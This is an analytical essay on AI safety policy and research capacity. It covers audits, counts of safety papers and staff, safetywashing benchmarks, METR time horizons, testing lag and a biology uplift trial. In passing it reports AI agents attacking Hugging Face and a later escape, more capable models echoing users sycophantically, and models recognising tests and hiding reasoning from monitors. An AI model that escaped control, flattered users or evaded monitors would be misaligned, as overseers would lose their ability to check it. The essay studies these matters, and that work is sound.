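The best argument for a single national standard is that auditors are scarce, and one thorough audit is more useful than several that cover slightly different questions. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, also says inconsistent state rules are especially hard on small businesses. That may be true of AI laws in general, but it is a weak objection to duties that apply only to the largest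 developers.

Supporters of state laws reply that Congress may set a low standard and then not update it for years. In June, 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against an earlier House draft that would have frozen state AI laws for three years. One of them was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own bill on safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers failed after the White House said it was "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A federal minimum that states could exceed would address most of this concern, though courts would have to decide which state laws are stricter.

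None of these federal proposals is law. Democrats, who have mostly resisted overriding state laws, won both houses of Congress in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January will have to start again. Meanwhile, President Trump has ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

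### When checks become paperwork

The main objection to all these instruments is that a company can satisfy them without becoming safer. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Its makers and operators had completed a safety case for it the year before. An official review found the document full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because the type had flown for over 30 years. The people who wrote the case were documenting a conclusion they already held, and the independent adviser didn't stop them.

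AI companies could easily do the same. Anthropic's older framework promised an outside review about once a year, but the review would check only whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether they worked. A company could pass such a review every year while the risk grew. The paperwork also takes up time that safety staff might otherwise spend looking for faults.

One argument for written safety policies, even dull ones, is that they make it harder for companies to lower their standards quietly. Outsiders have noticed several changes because the earlier versions were in writing. Stelling and colleagues showed that xAI changed "would" to "may" in many of its promises between February and August 2025, and that Google DeepMind replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function". Several companies have also weakened their pledges to pause development.

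Some checks are much harder to satisfy with paperwork than others. An auditor can stage an escape without warning, repeat a test that the company says it passed, or ask a junior engineer what happened to the last concern she raised. The Nimrod's reviewers could have inspected the aircraft for places where fuel might leak onto hot pipes. These checks cost more and need access that companies are often reluctant to give, which is a good reason for the law to require that access.

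Even a good check is useful only if it can change what the company does. The Future of Life Institute criticised OpenAI because its leaders can overrule its internal safety advisers, and said it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. The same leaders would decide whether to act on an auditor's warning. Companies could publish how often an audit or a safety case had delayed a release or changed a design. If neither had ever happened after several years and many releases, outsiders would have good reason to suspect that the checks were a formality.

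## How much safety research is done

Outside checks depend on tests and methods that safety researchers develop, and many people in AI think far too little of this research is done. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wrote in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) that safety research was lagging, and put it at only 1–3% of AI publications. The paper has 25 authors, including several of the best-known researchers in the field, and appeared in *Science* in May 2024.

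The complaint that safety research lags can mean three things. Researchers may put too little effort into safety compared with making AI more capable. Good results may arrive only after companies have released the systems that needed them. Or studies may be out of date when published because companies have already replaced the models tested. A large field could still produce late or outdated results, so counts of papers, people and money test only the complaint about effort.

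### Papers at the main conferences

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, the most recent count, covers all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026 at the three main machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety.

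| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety's share | Other papers per safety paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | 299 |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 140 |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 150 |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | 103 |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 65 |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 23 |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 15 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | 11 |

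The share of papers about safety rose about 25-fold, but that figure depends on nine papers from 2019. If the model missed another nine that year, the rise was about 12-fold. The increase since 2023, from 1.5% to 8.3%, is more reliable because it is based on more papers.

Classification errors probably don't explain the rise. Even if the model was wrong about all nine papers from 2019, its error rate would be one in 300, and the same rate in 2026 would account for only about 40 of the 999. But the team acknowledges that the boundary between safety and the neighbouring classes is fuzzy. More papers will fall near that boundary as more researchers describe their work in safety terms.

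Four topics make up 73% of the safety papers. The largest is interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, with 657 papers. The other three are training models to behave as intended (457), making them resist inputs designed to fool them (298), and red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its faults (286).

Some topics are almost absent. Only nine papers in eight years were about control, which aims to stop a model from doing damage even if it tries to. Five used "model organisms", models deliberately given a fault so that researchers can study it. Each paper is counted under only one topic, so some work on control may be listed under monitoring (53) or safeguards (199). The count also leaves out workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts, where researchers publish much of their safety work.

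Most of the growth came from researchers outside the established safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to a safety organisation or funder on the team's list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers the team could check had such a link. This could mean that ordinary machine-learning researchers now take safety seriously, or that the "safety" label now covers work with little bearing on serious harm. The team had no score for how much each paper mattered to large-scale risks. It found that language models judged this poorly and that people could disagree.

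### Why an older count can't extend the trend

Before this count, the usual figure for safety research was about 2% of all AI research. It comes from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks scientific publications. The observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 articles on AI safety between 2017 and 2022, with annual output growing by 315%. A later update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, counted about 45,000 articles between 2018 and 2023, with growth of 312%, and again put the share at about 2%.

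The two counts can't be combined to show that safety research has quadrupled its share since 2022, because they give different figures for the same years. In the count of conference papers, safety research never exceeded 1.0% in any year up to 2022. A combined graph would show it at 2% until 2022, falling to 1.5% in 2023 and then rising sharply, but the fall would only reflect the switch from one count to the other.

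The two counts of safety research differ partly because they use different definitions of safety. Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory deliberately uses a broad definition, which covers explainability and undesired bias as well as alignment with human intentions. The conference count puts explainability and fairness in separate classes. The Observatory also includes English-language articles from across the scientific literature, while the conference count covers three highly selective venues.

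Georgetown's 2% is also a poor measure of change over time, because each figure is a six-year average and the two periods share five years. Safety's share could have risen noticeably in 2023 without moving the average much.

The Georgetown data are more useful for comparing safety with other topics over a similar period. Researchers published more than 130,000 articles on large language models between 2019 and 2024, and annual output grew by 886%, or almost tenfold, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. Annual output on safety grew about fourfold between 2018 and 2023. Medical uses of AI accounted for about 10% of AI research, five times safety's share.

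Safety's share of AI research also varies by country. Between 2017 and 2021, safety made up 5% of AI papers by American authors but only 1% of those by Chinese authors, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024). The data exclude articles published only in Chinese, so the Chinese figure may be too high or too low.

Semafor's reporter also gives the case against alarm, which is that 30,000 papers is a lot for such a young technology, and that few people probably wrote about car safety before the Model T went on sale. This is a fair objection to calling 2% obviously too low, since nobody knows what the right percentage is. But carmakers could learn from thousands of small crashes, and some AI failures could be too large to learn from in that way.

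### People

Estimates of how many people work on AI safety are rough and hard to reconcile. Olson (2026) wrote in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column on a news digest site, gives her count as about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is about 3.4% of the four companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000.

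That percentage is low partly because the companies also employ salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. If only half of the 11,000 worked on research and engineering, 373 would still be less than 7% of them. The average also combines companies with very different numbers of safety staff. Mentat cites reports of about 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

In September 2025, about 1,100 people worked full-time at organisations involved in AI safety, by a rough count that includes the safety teams at some AI companies. About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. The total in 2022 was about 400. The technical workforce has grown by about 21% a year since 2010, doubling roughly every three and a half years.

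These figures leave out many Chinese research groups and many academics who work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation. They also include people who do other work. A member of one university centre with 25 people in the count thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant to the risks of advanced AI.

Estimates of OpenAI's safety staff depend heavily on what counts as safety work. The 2025 count included 15 people at the company in technical safety and 10 in governance, while Mentat cites about 200 for early 2026. OpenAI may have hired many more people in between, but the larger figure probably also includes jobs such as handling abuse by users, which the 2025 count left out.

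Older figures have the same problem. The State of AI Report (2022), an annual review of the industry, estimated that 300 safety researchers worked at large AI laboratories, up from under 100 a year earlier. Another estimate from 2022 was about 300 technical safety researchers in the entire field, so the two must have counted different people. Because estimates for a single year disagree this much, the difference between the report's 300 and Olson's 373 four years later is not a reliable measure of how many safety staff the companies added.

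### Money

Spending would be a better measure of effort than staff numbers, because AI experiments need expensive computing power. Leading AI companies don't appear to publish what they spend on safety. OpenAI was unusual in publicly promising a specific share of its computing power, 20%, to its Superalignment team, but it reportedly didn't keep that promise.

Judging by the available figures, spending on safety could easily fall behind spending on training. Bengio and colleagues reported that investment in training the most advanced models was tripling every year, which would make it 27 times as large after three years. If safety spending grew only as fast as the technical safety workforce, it would less than double in that time, and its ratio to training investment would fall by a factor of about 15. Safety spending may well have grown faster than the workforce, since researchers now run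 larger experiments. Even so, a company can double its safety team while spending a smaller share of its resources on safety.

Bengio and colleagues therefore called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They described this as comparable to funding for making AI more capable. Unlike OpenAI's fixed pledge, this amount would grow with their budgets.

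They argued that larger models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable, but that many safety problems are unlikely to disappear as models improve and need dedicated research. Researchers have neglected many of these problems, so more work could still make a lot of progress. Society would lose far more by preparing too late than by preparing too early.

These are good reasons to spend more, but they don't show that the share should be a third. The paper doesn't estimate what the research would cost or how many capable people could do it. Its list of challenges is so broad, including bias, testing for dangerous abilities and defending society against AI-enabled attacks, that a company could get much closer to a third by relabelling work it already does. For example, making customer support software refuse fewer reasonable requests might count as work on "ethical use".

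Even so, the gap between current effort and the proposal is probably too large for definitions to explain. A third of the 11,000 employees at the four companies in Olson's count would be about 3,700 people, ten times as many as she found working on safety. Headcount is not the same as budget, but a tenfold gap leaves a lot of room for error. Supporters of a crude target can also argue that a company is more likely to meet a number that outsiders can check than a promise to spend "enough".

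### What companies publish

Published work probably overstates the share of companies' research that is about safety, because companies have commercial reasons to keep other kinds of research secret. Competitors usually gain more from a better way to train a model than from a method for finding its faults, and publishing the latter improves the company's reputation. Companies also withhold some safety research to avoid helping attackers, but they seem to withhold much more of their research on improving frontier models.

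Suppose a company runs 100 research projects, of which five are about safety. It publishes four of those five, but only 19 of the other 95. Safety then makes up 17% of its publications but only 5% of its research. If the company becomes more secretive and publishes only six of the other 95, safety's share of its publications rises to 40%, although its research hasn't changed.

Something similar may have affected the conference count. Semafor reported in 2024 that big technology companies were publishing fewer papers and keeping most breakthroughs to themselves. If capability research has disappeared from conferences faster than safety research, secrecy explains part of the rise from 0.3% to 8.3%. Secrecy is unlikely to be the main cause, because the number of safety papers, which doesn't depend on what else companies publish, also rose more than a hundredfold.

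Counts of a company's research can also show a false trend if they leave out some of the places it publishes. One comparison used the titles of research posts on the companies' main websites up to 2025, and found the share about safety rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. It left out a separate site where Anthropic publishes much of its safety research. The comparison covered only 59 posts from OpenAI and 86 from Anthropic, so a few dozen missing posts could reverse the result.

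Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published a total of 80 papers on preventing large-scale misuse and accidents between January 2022 and July 2024. Few or none covered model organisms, the safety of many AI systems acting together, or designs that are safe from the start. Companies may have little reason to study these topics, since doing so improves a product less than, say, training a model to follow instructions.

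### When a technique stops counting as safety research

Some safety research is left out of the counts because it succeeds and is no longer classed as safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop it, and companies then found that it also made chatbots more useful. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, the number of papers on it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, as it went from a safety topic to standard practice.

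Whether those 1,777 papers are safety research is debatable. Many probably aim to make a better product, and counting them all would make the field look much larger, but excluding them all would omit work that reduces some kinds of harm. A count with a fixed definition can still measure change, but it will miss any useful work that has moved outside it.

### Safety scores that measure ability

Researchers can also appear to make progress on safety when models have only become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) give that name to presenting such gains as progress on safety, whether or not anyone means to mislead. They tested how closely scores on well-known safety benchmarks followed general ability.

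They began with 26 chat models and their scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Each model's scores went into a single figure for ability:

ability = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is the model's score on the first benchmark, adjusted so that all 12 benchmarks have the same average and spread. A standard statistical method sets the weights, w, to separate the models as widely as possible. The resulting weighted score accounted for 71% of the variation in the models' benchmark scores.

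Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by ability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings. They give correlations as percentages, so 100% means identical rankings, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. They treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

| Safety benchmark | What a good score requires | Correlation with ability |
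|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text-based games | −49.9% |
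| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

*The bitter lesson for AI safety research*, a research team's summary of its own work, reports that about half of the safety benchmarks the team examined correlated strongly with model ability. A company could improve its score on any of those benchmarks by training a larger model, without doing any safety research.

The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of benchmark. Suppose two models answer questions with two options. One is right 60% of the time and always claims to be 60% sure, so its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated. The other is right 90% of the time and always claims to be certain, so it is overconfident. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, averages the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome:

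- First model: 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24
- Second model: 0.9 × (1 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0 − 1)² = 0.10

The overconfident model gets the better score because it is more accurate. Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across the chat models that Ren and colleagues tested, while a measure of only the gap between confidence and accuracy had a 20.1% correlation. The Brier score is still useful for comparing two ways of calibrating the same model, but when it is used to rank different models, it mostly reflects which is more accurate.

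Ren and colleagues want "safety research" to mean work on goals that can be separated from general ability. This definition helps people decide where extra effort is needed, since companies will improve general ability anyway, but it is too narrow as a definition of safety itself. If a more capable model gives fewer wrong drug doses, patients are safer, whatever caused the improvement. The problem with safetywashing is who gets credit for the improvement and what people expect from the next model.

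A low correlation with ability doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, because a test that measures nothing useful would also be unrelated to ability. Their results come from models available by 2024, so the exact figures may not hold for newer ones. The negative correlation for sycophancy is still some of the best evidence for the view of Bengio and colleagues that safety problems need dedicated work, because more capable models were more likely to simply agree with the user.

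Their findings also roughly indicate how much of the conference count might be open to this objection. The two most exposed categories are training models to behave as intended and supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully judge, which together account for 621 of the 2,328 safety papers. Removing all of them would cut safety's share for 2019–2026 from 4.2% to 3.1%. That removes too much, since many of those papers surely contain real safety work, but even so, most of the safety papers remain.

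### What a rising share shows about keeping pace

The conference count shows that far more researchers now work on safety and that leading conferences accept their papers. The 2% figure that some still cite as current comes from data that end in 2023. The complaint that too little effort goes into safety is therefore weaker than it was for published research, but it is still plausible for the companies' own staff and budgets, where the evidence is poorest.

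But a higher share of papers doesn't necessarily mean that safety research is keeping pace with development. Safety researchers don't need to match capability researchers paper for paper, because one good method for catching a fault could protect users of every model. However, a company can make its models more capable without a new paper by buying more computing power. Researchers could therefore solve the hardest safety problems while safety's share of papers stayed at 8%, or leave them unsolved even if it reached 20%.

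Only 45 of the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences were about the safety of several AI systems acting together, although hundreds of agents worked together in the Hugging Face attack.

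## Whether testing can keep up with releases

Even with enough staff and money, safety research could produce its results too late, because companies may replace the models tested in a study before anyone reads it. How much this matters depends on how fast models improve and how long it takes to test them.

### How fast models improve

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many AI benchmarks into one Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year. Since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median model has stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. One issue of Zvi's weekly newsletter, *AI #195* from November 2026, covers new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

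A new leader may be only slightly better than the last one, so counting changes of lead doesn't show how much models improve. The evaluator METR measures improvement with a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take, then has a model attempt each task six times. It fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people needed, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

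*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. After a further update in November, the figure was about 3.6 months, according to a report by The Information relayed in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

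The doubling time is better established than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the normal difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

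### How long testing takes

OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. By April 2025 it was giving testers only days, sometimes less than a week, according to a Financial Times report summarised in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that testers of the o3 model were among those given days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the Financial Times's eight sources also described the tests as less thorough and short of resources.

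A shorter test isn't always worse, since a computer can run thousands of automated tasks overnight, so the complaint about thoroughness is more worrying than the number of days. These accounts also describe only OpenAI in early 2025, and the company has since adopted requirements that it accepts will slow its releases.

Even automated tests can be slow. A time horizon evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, which should take a day, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that it typically takes at least one to two weeks. Equipment breaks, some tasks are faulty, and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating. METR also can't test every model. At the start of September 2026, it had published no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

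Studies of a company or of human behaviour take much longer. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, assessing how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They published their report a week after finishing. A trial in which people use a model for weeks can take most of a year to reach publication.

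### A formula for the lag

A simple model shows how far behind a study will be. Suppose the best models' horizon is H when the study begins, and it doubles every d months. After d months it is 2H, after 2d months it is 4H, and after T months it is H × 2^(T/d). If the study takes T months from start to publication, the horizon has meanwhile grown by a factor of

2^(T/d).

The table applies this to four lengths of study, using the three published doubling times.

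| Study | Length | Doubling every 7 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One METR horizon evaluation | 2 weeks | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.1 |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | 85 days | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Six months of testing, as for GPT-4 | 183 days | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| A trial of help for novices in biology | 237 days | 2.2 | 4.5 | 6.3 |

By the same formula, researchers must finish within d × log₂1.5, or about 0.58d, to publish before the horizon has grown by half. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, they have 52 days, which is less than the 57 days the biology trial's laboratory work alone took.

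### The biology trial

Governments and AI companies worry that chatbots could help people without training to make biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of help in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no language models, while the others could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with their safety filters switched off. Everyone worked alone, in 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025.

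The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), so there was no sign that the models helped people finish. There were some signs that the models helped with individual tasks and steps. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded and 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that access to models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

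The trial was too small to rule out substantial help. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to finish the core tasks, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

Participants gained access to newer models during the trial, including OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. The paper appeared on 18 February 2026, 237 days after the first session. The best models' horizon had by then grown between 2.2-fold and 6.3-fold, according to the formula.

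### What the formula leaves out

A model that can handle software tasks six times as long won't necessarily give a novice six times as much help in a laboratory. In a note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model must use a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but this doesn't show how fast models are improving at guiding a novice through hands-on laboratory work.

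The difficulty also lay partly with the participants. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Better models may not remove that obstacle, but they could remove others, such as the models' frequent mistakes with genetic sequences, which held people back in one of the core tasks.

The formula treats every doubling as an equal improvement, which is doubtful even for software. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

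Test tasks are also tidier than real work. If the best models have a horizon of about a working week, they should complete nearly all tasks that take a person two to four hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of such tasks on their own in real research at the company in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Models were therefore improving quickly at real work too, but from a much lower level than METR's tests would suggest.

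The lag could also be larger than the formula gives, because the formula assumes a constant doubling time. If the doubling time halved during the biology trial, from 89 days to about 45, the factor for a trial of the same length would be squared, from 6.3 to about 40. METR estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. On Anthropic's index the speed-up was 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

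That estimate should be treated with caution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar measure of its own models, according to Mother Jones. Outsiders can't check whether the two companies really differ.

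Part of a study can also remain useful after the models it tested are out of date. The success rate of people without language models doesn't depend on the latest release, so the next trial can be compared with the old one. But the estimate of how much the models help does become outdated. Anyone who cites the biology trial in December 2026 as evidence that chatbots barely help novices is relying on results from models about 17 months old.

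### How tests wear out

A test can become unreliable before researchers have a replacement. Most of the tasks behind METR's original time-horizon figures took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January 2026, but only 31 took eight hours or longer. On 8 May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

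Testers have too few tasks that the best models fail. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, at which its success rate falls to 50%. If a model completes almost every task, there are few failures from which to estimate that length, and small errors change the estimate a lot. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for errors in the human times could lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

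METR published a new set of measurements on 20 November, more than six months after the warning about the old set. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the new set in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, on which models did worse than on coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, they more than tripled over those six months, while METR had no reliable way to measure the best models.

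Longer tasks are also slower to prepare. Suppose METR wanted 30 tasks that each take a person 40 hours, and had three people do each one. That would take 3,600 hours, or about two years of one person's work. Each time the horizon doubles, so does the time needed for tasks of the new length. METR can hire more people or estimate the times, as it has for some tasks, but estimates make the results less certain.

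Other testers are adding tests quickly. In July 2026, Epoch AI had just added 13 benchmarks to those it tracks, after adding nine the month before. In MirrorCode, one of its own new tests, AI systems rebuild real programs from scratch and can work for weeks at a time. Epoch developed it with METR to find the limits of AI coding, but the best model already scored 56% two weeks after the launch, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A new test may therefore have only about half its range left to measure further progress soon after it appears.

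Forecasts also go out of date quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra of METR explains that she made predictions about AI's software skills in 2026 and within about a month thought they were much too conservative.

Changes in how models work can also make a method less effective. Many monitors look for problems in a model's written reasoning, but they become less useful if that reasoning reveals less. A news report in September described a new OpenAI design that makes the reasoning less visible to people. Tests similarly become less useful when models recognise them. In both cases, a method can keep producing reassuring results after it has stopped detecting much, which is more dangerous than a benchmark that is obviously too easy.

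### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers have to decide what to do while the evidence is incomplete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

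The biology trial shows why faster testing doesn't fully resolve the dilemma. Written tests of biological knowledge are quick, and the best models outperformed experts on some of them. A government relying on those tests in 2025 might have concluded that chatbots could turn novices into competent virologists. The trial found a much smaller effect, so the written tests probably overstated how much the 2025 models could help a novice. But better models were in use by the time the trial appeared, and its results may understate what today's models can do.

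How long a government can wait for trial results depends on how soon it expects serious harm. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, said in November, speaking for himself, that there was a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow a government. A new trial as long as the biology one would take nearly eight months to produce results. Mother Jones describes a timetable as short as Christiano's as an outlier even among people who fear extreme risks from AI, most of whom expect such dangers to be a few years away. Someone who expects them in five years has time for several trials, though each would start with different models.

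Having early measures lapse unless new evidence supports them limits the damage from any that prove ineffective. A government could require filters on certain biological questions for a year, pay for a trial during that year, and decide beforehand which results would end the requirement. This works less well if the rule creates an industry with an interest in keeping it, or if nobody pays for the trial.

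### Learning from release

Developers have a serious argument for releasing models before the evidence is complete. No laboratory test can anticipate everything a billion people will try. Under iterative deployment, a company releases models often and uses what it learns from their failures to improve the next one. At 1.2 billion uses a week, ChatGPT would take about 25 minutes to supply the three million trials needed to rule out a one-in-a-million failure rate.

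Frequent releases also make each step smaller. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, a model released seven weeks after the last one has a horizon about 1.5 times as long. With one release a year, it would be about 17 times as long, and users and regulators would have to adjust all at once. Slower releases would therefore help little if companies kept improving their models in private at the same speed.

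But a billion uses provide evidence only if someone notices the failures and reports them. Users will report crashes, but they won't notice many wrong answers. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students without feedback kept following an adviser that was always wrong.

Events in 2026 support one part of the case for iterative deployment, that developers can learn from failures. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a monitoring system that flagged another escape within 15 minutes in September. However, the attack happened during an internal test, so OpenAI didn't need to release a model to learn from it.

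Small steps help only if a company finds the faults in one model before it builds the next, and it can find them too late. Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of the three break-ins it disclosed in July. A leading model keeps its lead for a median of seven weeks, so the lead would typically have changed about twice in that time.

Iterative deployment works well for finding problems such as a chatbot refusing harmless questions, but not for finding out whether a model can help someone make a weapon, because the first clear evidence could be an attack. A developer also can't withdraw a model after publishing the files that let anyone run it. Developers therefore have to test for risks like weapon-making before release, however long that takes.

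### Slow adoption in high-stakes fields

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the pace of new models is a poor guide to how quickly they will have effects. People and institutions have to change how they work before a new technology makes much difference, and this usually takes years or decades. Adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm, partly because hospitals, banks and regulators demand evidence first, and the delay leaves time to find and fix problems.

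If they are right, researchers should compare the length of a study with how long people will use the model, rather than with how long the model leads an index. Suppose a hospital spends eight months testing a diagnostic model and then uses it for five years. The study is still useful even if five better models have appeared in the meantime, because it describes the model the hospital is using.

Much of the evidence from 2026 fits this view. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose by only about seven percentage points in a year, to just under a quarter, while the leading models changed repeatedly. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data published by OpenAI and Google that AI's abilities in real work fall far short of what benchmarks suggest, and finds that the gap is widening. From June to October, the length of the real tasks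 that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted.

But people can adopt AI for high-stakes purposes without waiting for an institution to approve it. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to use a model, but its patients can already ask that model about a drug. OpenAI says its users increasingly ask about health and money.

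AI companies are the clearest exception to slow adoption. In October 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at customer prices, up 62% from September. These companies build and test the most capable models, and some of the year's worst incidents started inside them. Hugging Face hadn't adopted the agents that attacked it, so caution about new technology could not have protected it.

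Slow adoption leaves more time for some studies than for others. Researchers testing whether a model improves diagnoses in hospitals often have time for a long trial, as long as the supplier doesn't replace the product's model without telling anyone. Researchers testing whether an agent can break into other companies' computers have to finish before the developer first runs it with internet access, which may be months before the public hears of it.

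## Whether more capable AI speeds up safety research

Fast progress makes safety studies outdated, but also gives researchers better tools and more realistic models to study. AI developers have long argued that they need frontier models to do good safety work. Critics reply that each new model adds problems faster than it helps solve them.

### The argument over frontier models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the need to study frontier models as a major reason the company exists. Some of the worst dangers may appear only in models close to human ability. Some safety methods also work only with large models. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge, which is little use if neither can argue well. Researchers need to see how well their methods work as models grow, since the models they worry about most don't exist yet.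 If large models are very dangerous, proving it will probably require experiments on them.

Anthropic admitted that safety-minded developers face a difficult trade-off, because they could speed up the arrival of the technology they fear. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research, then began to release Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

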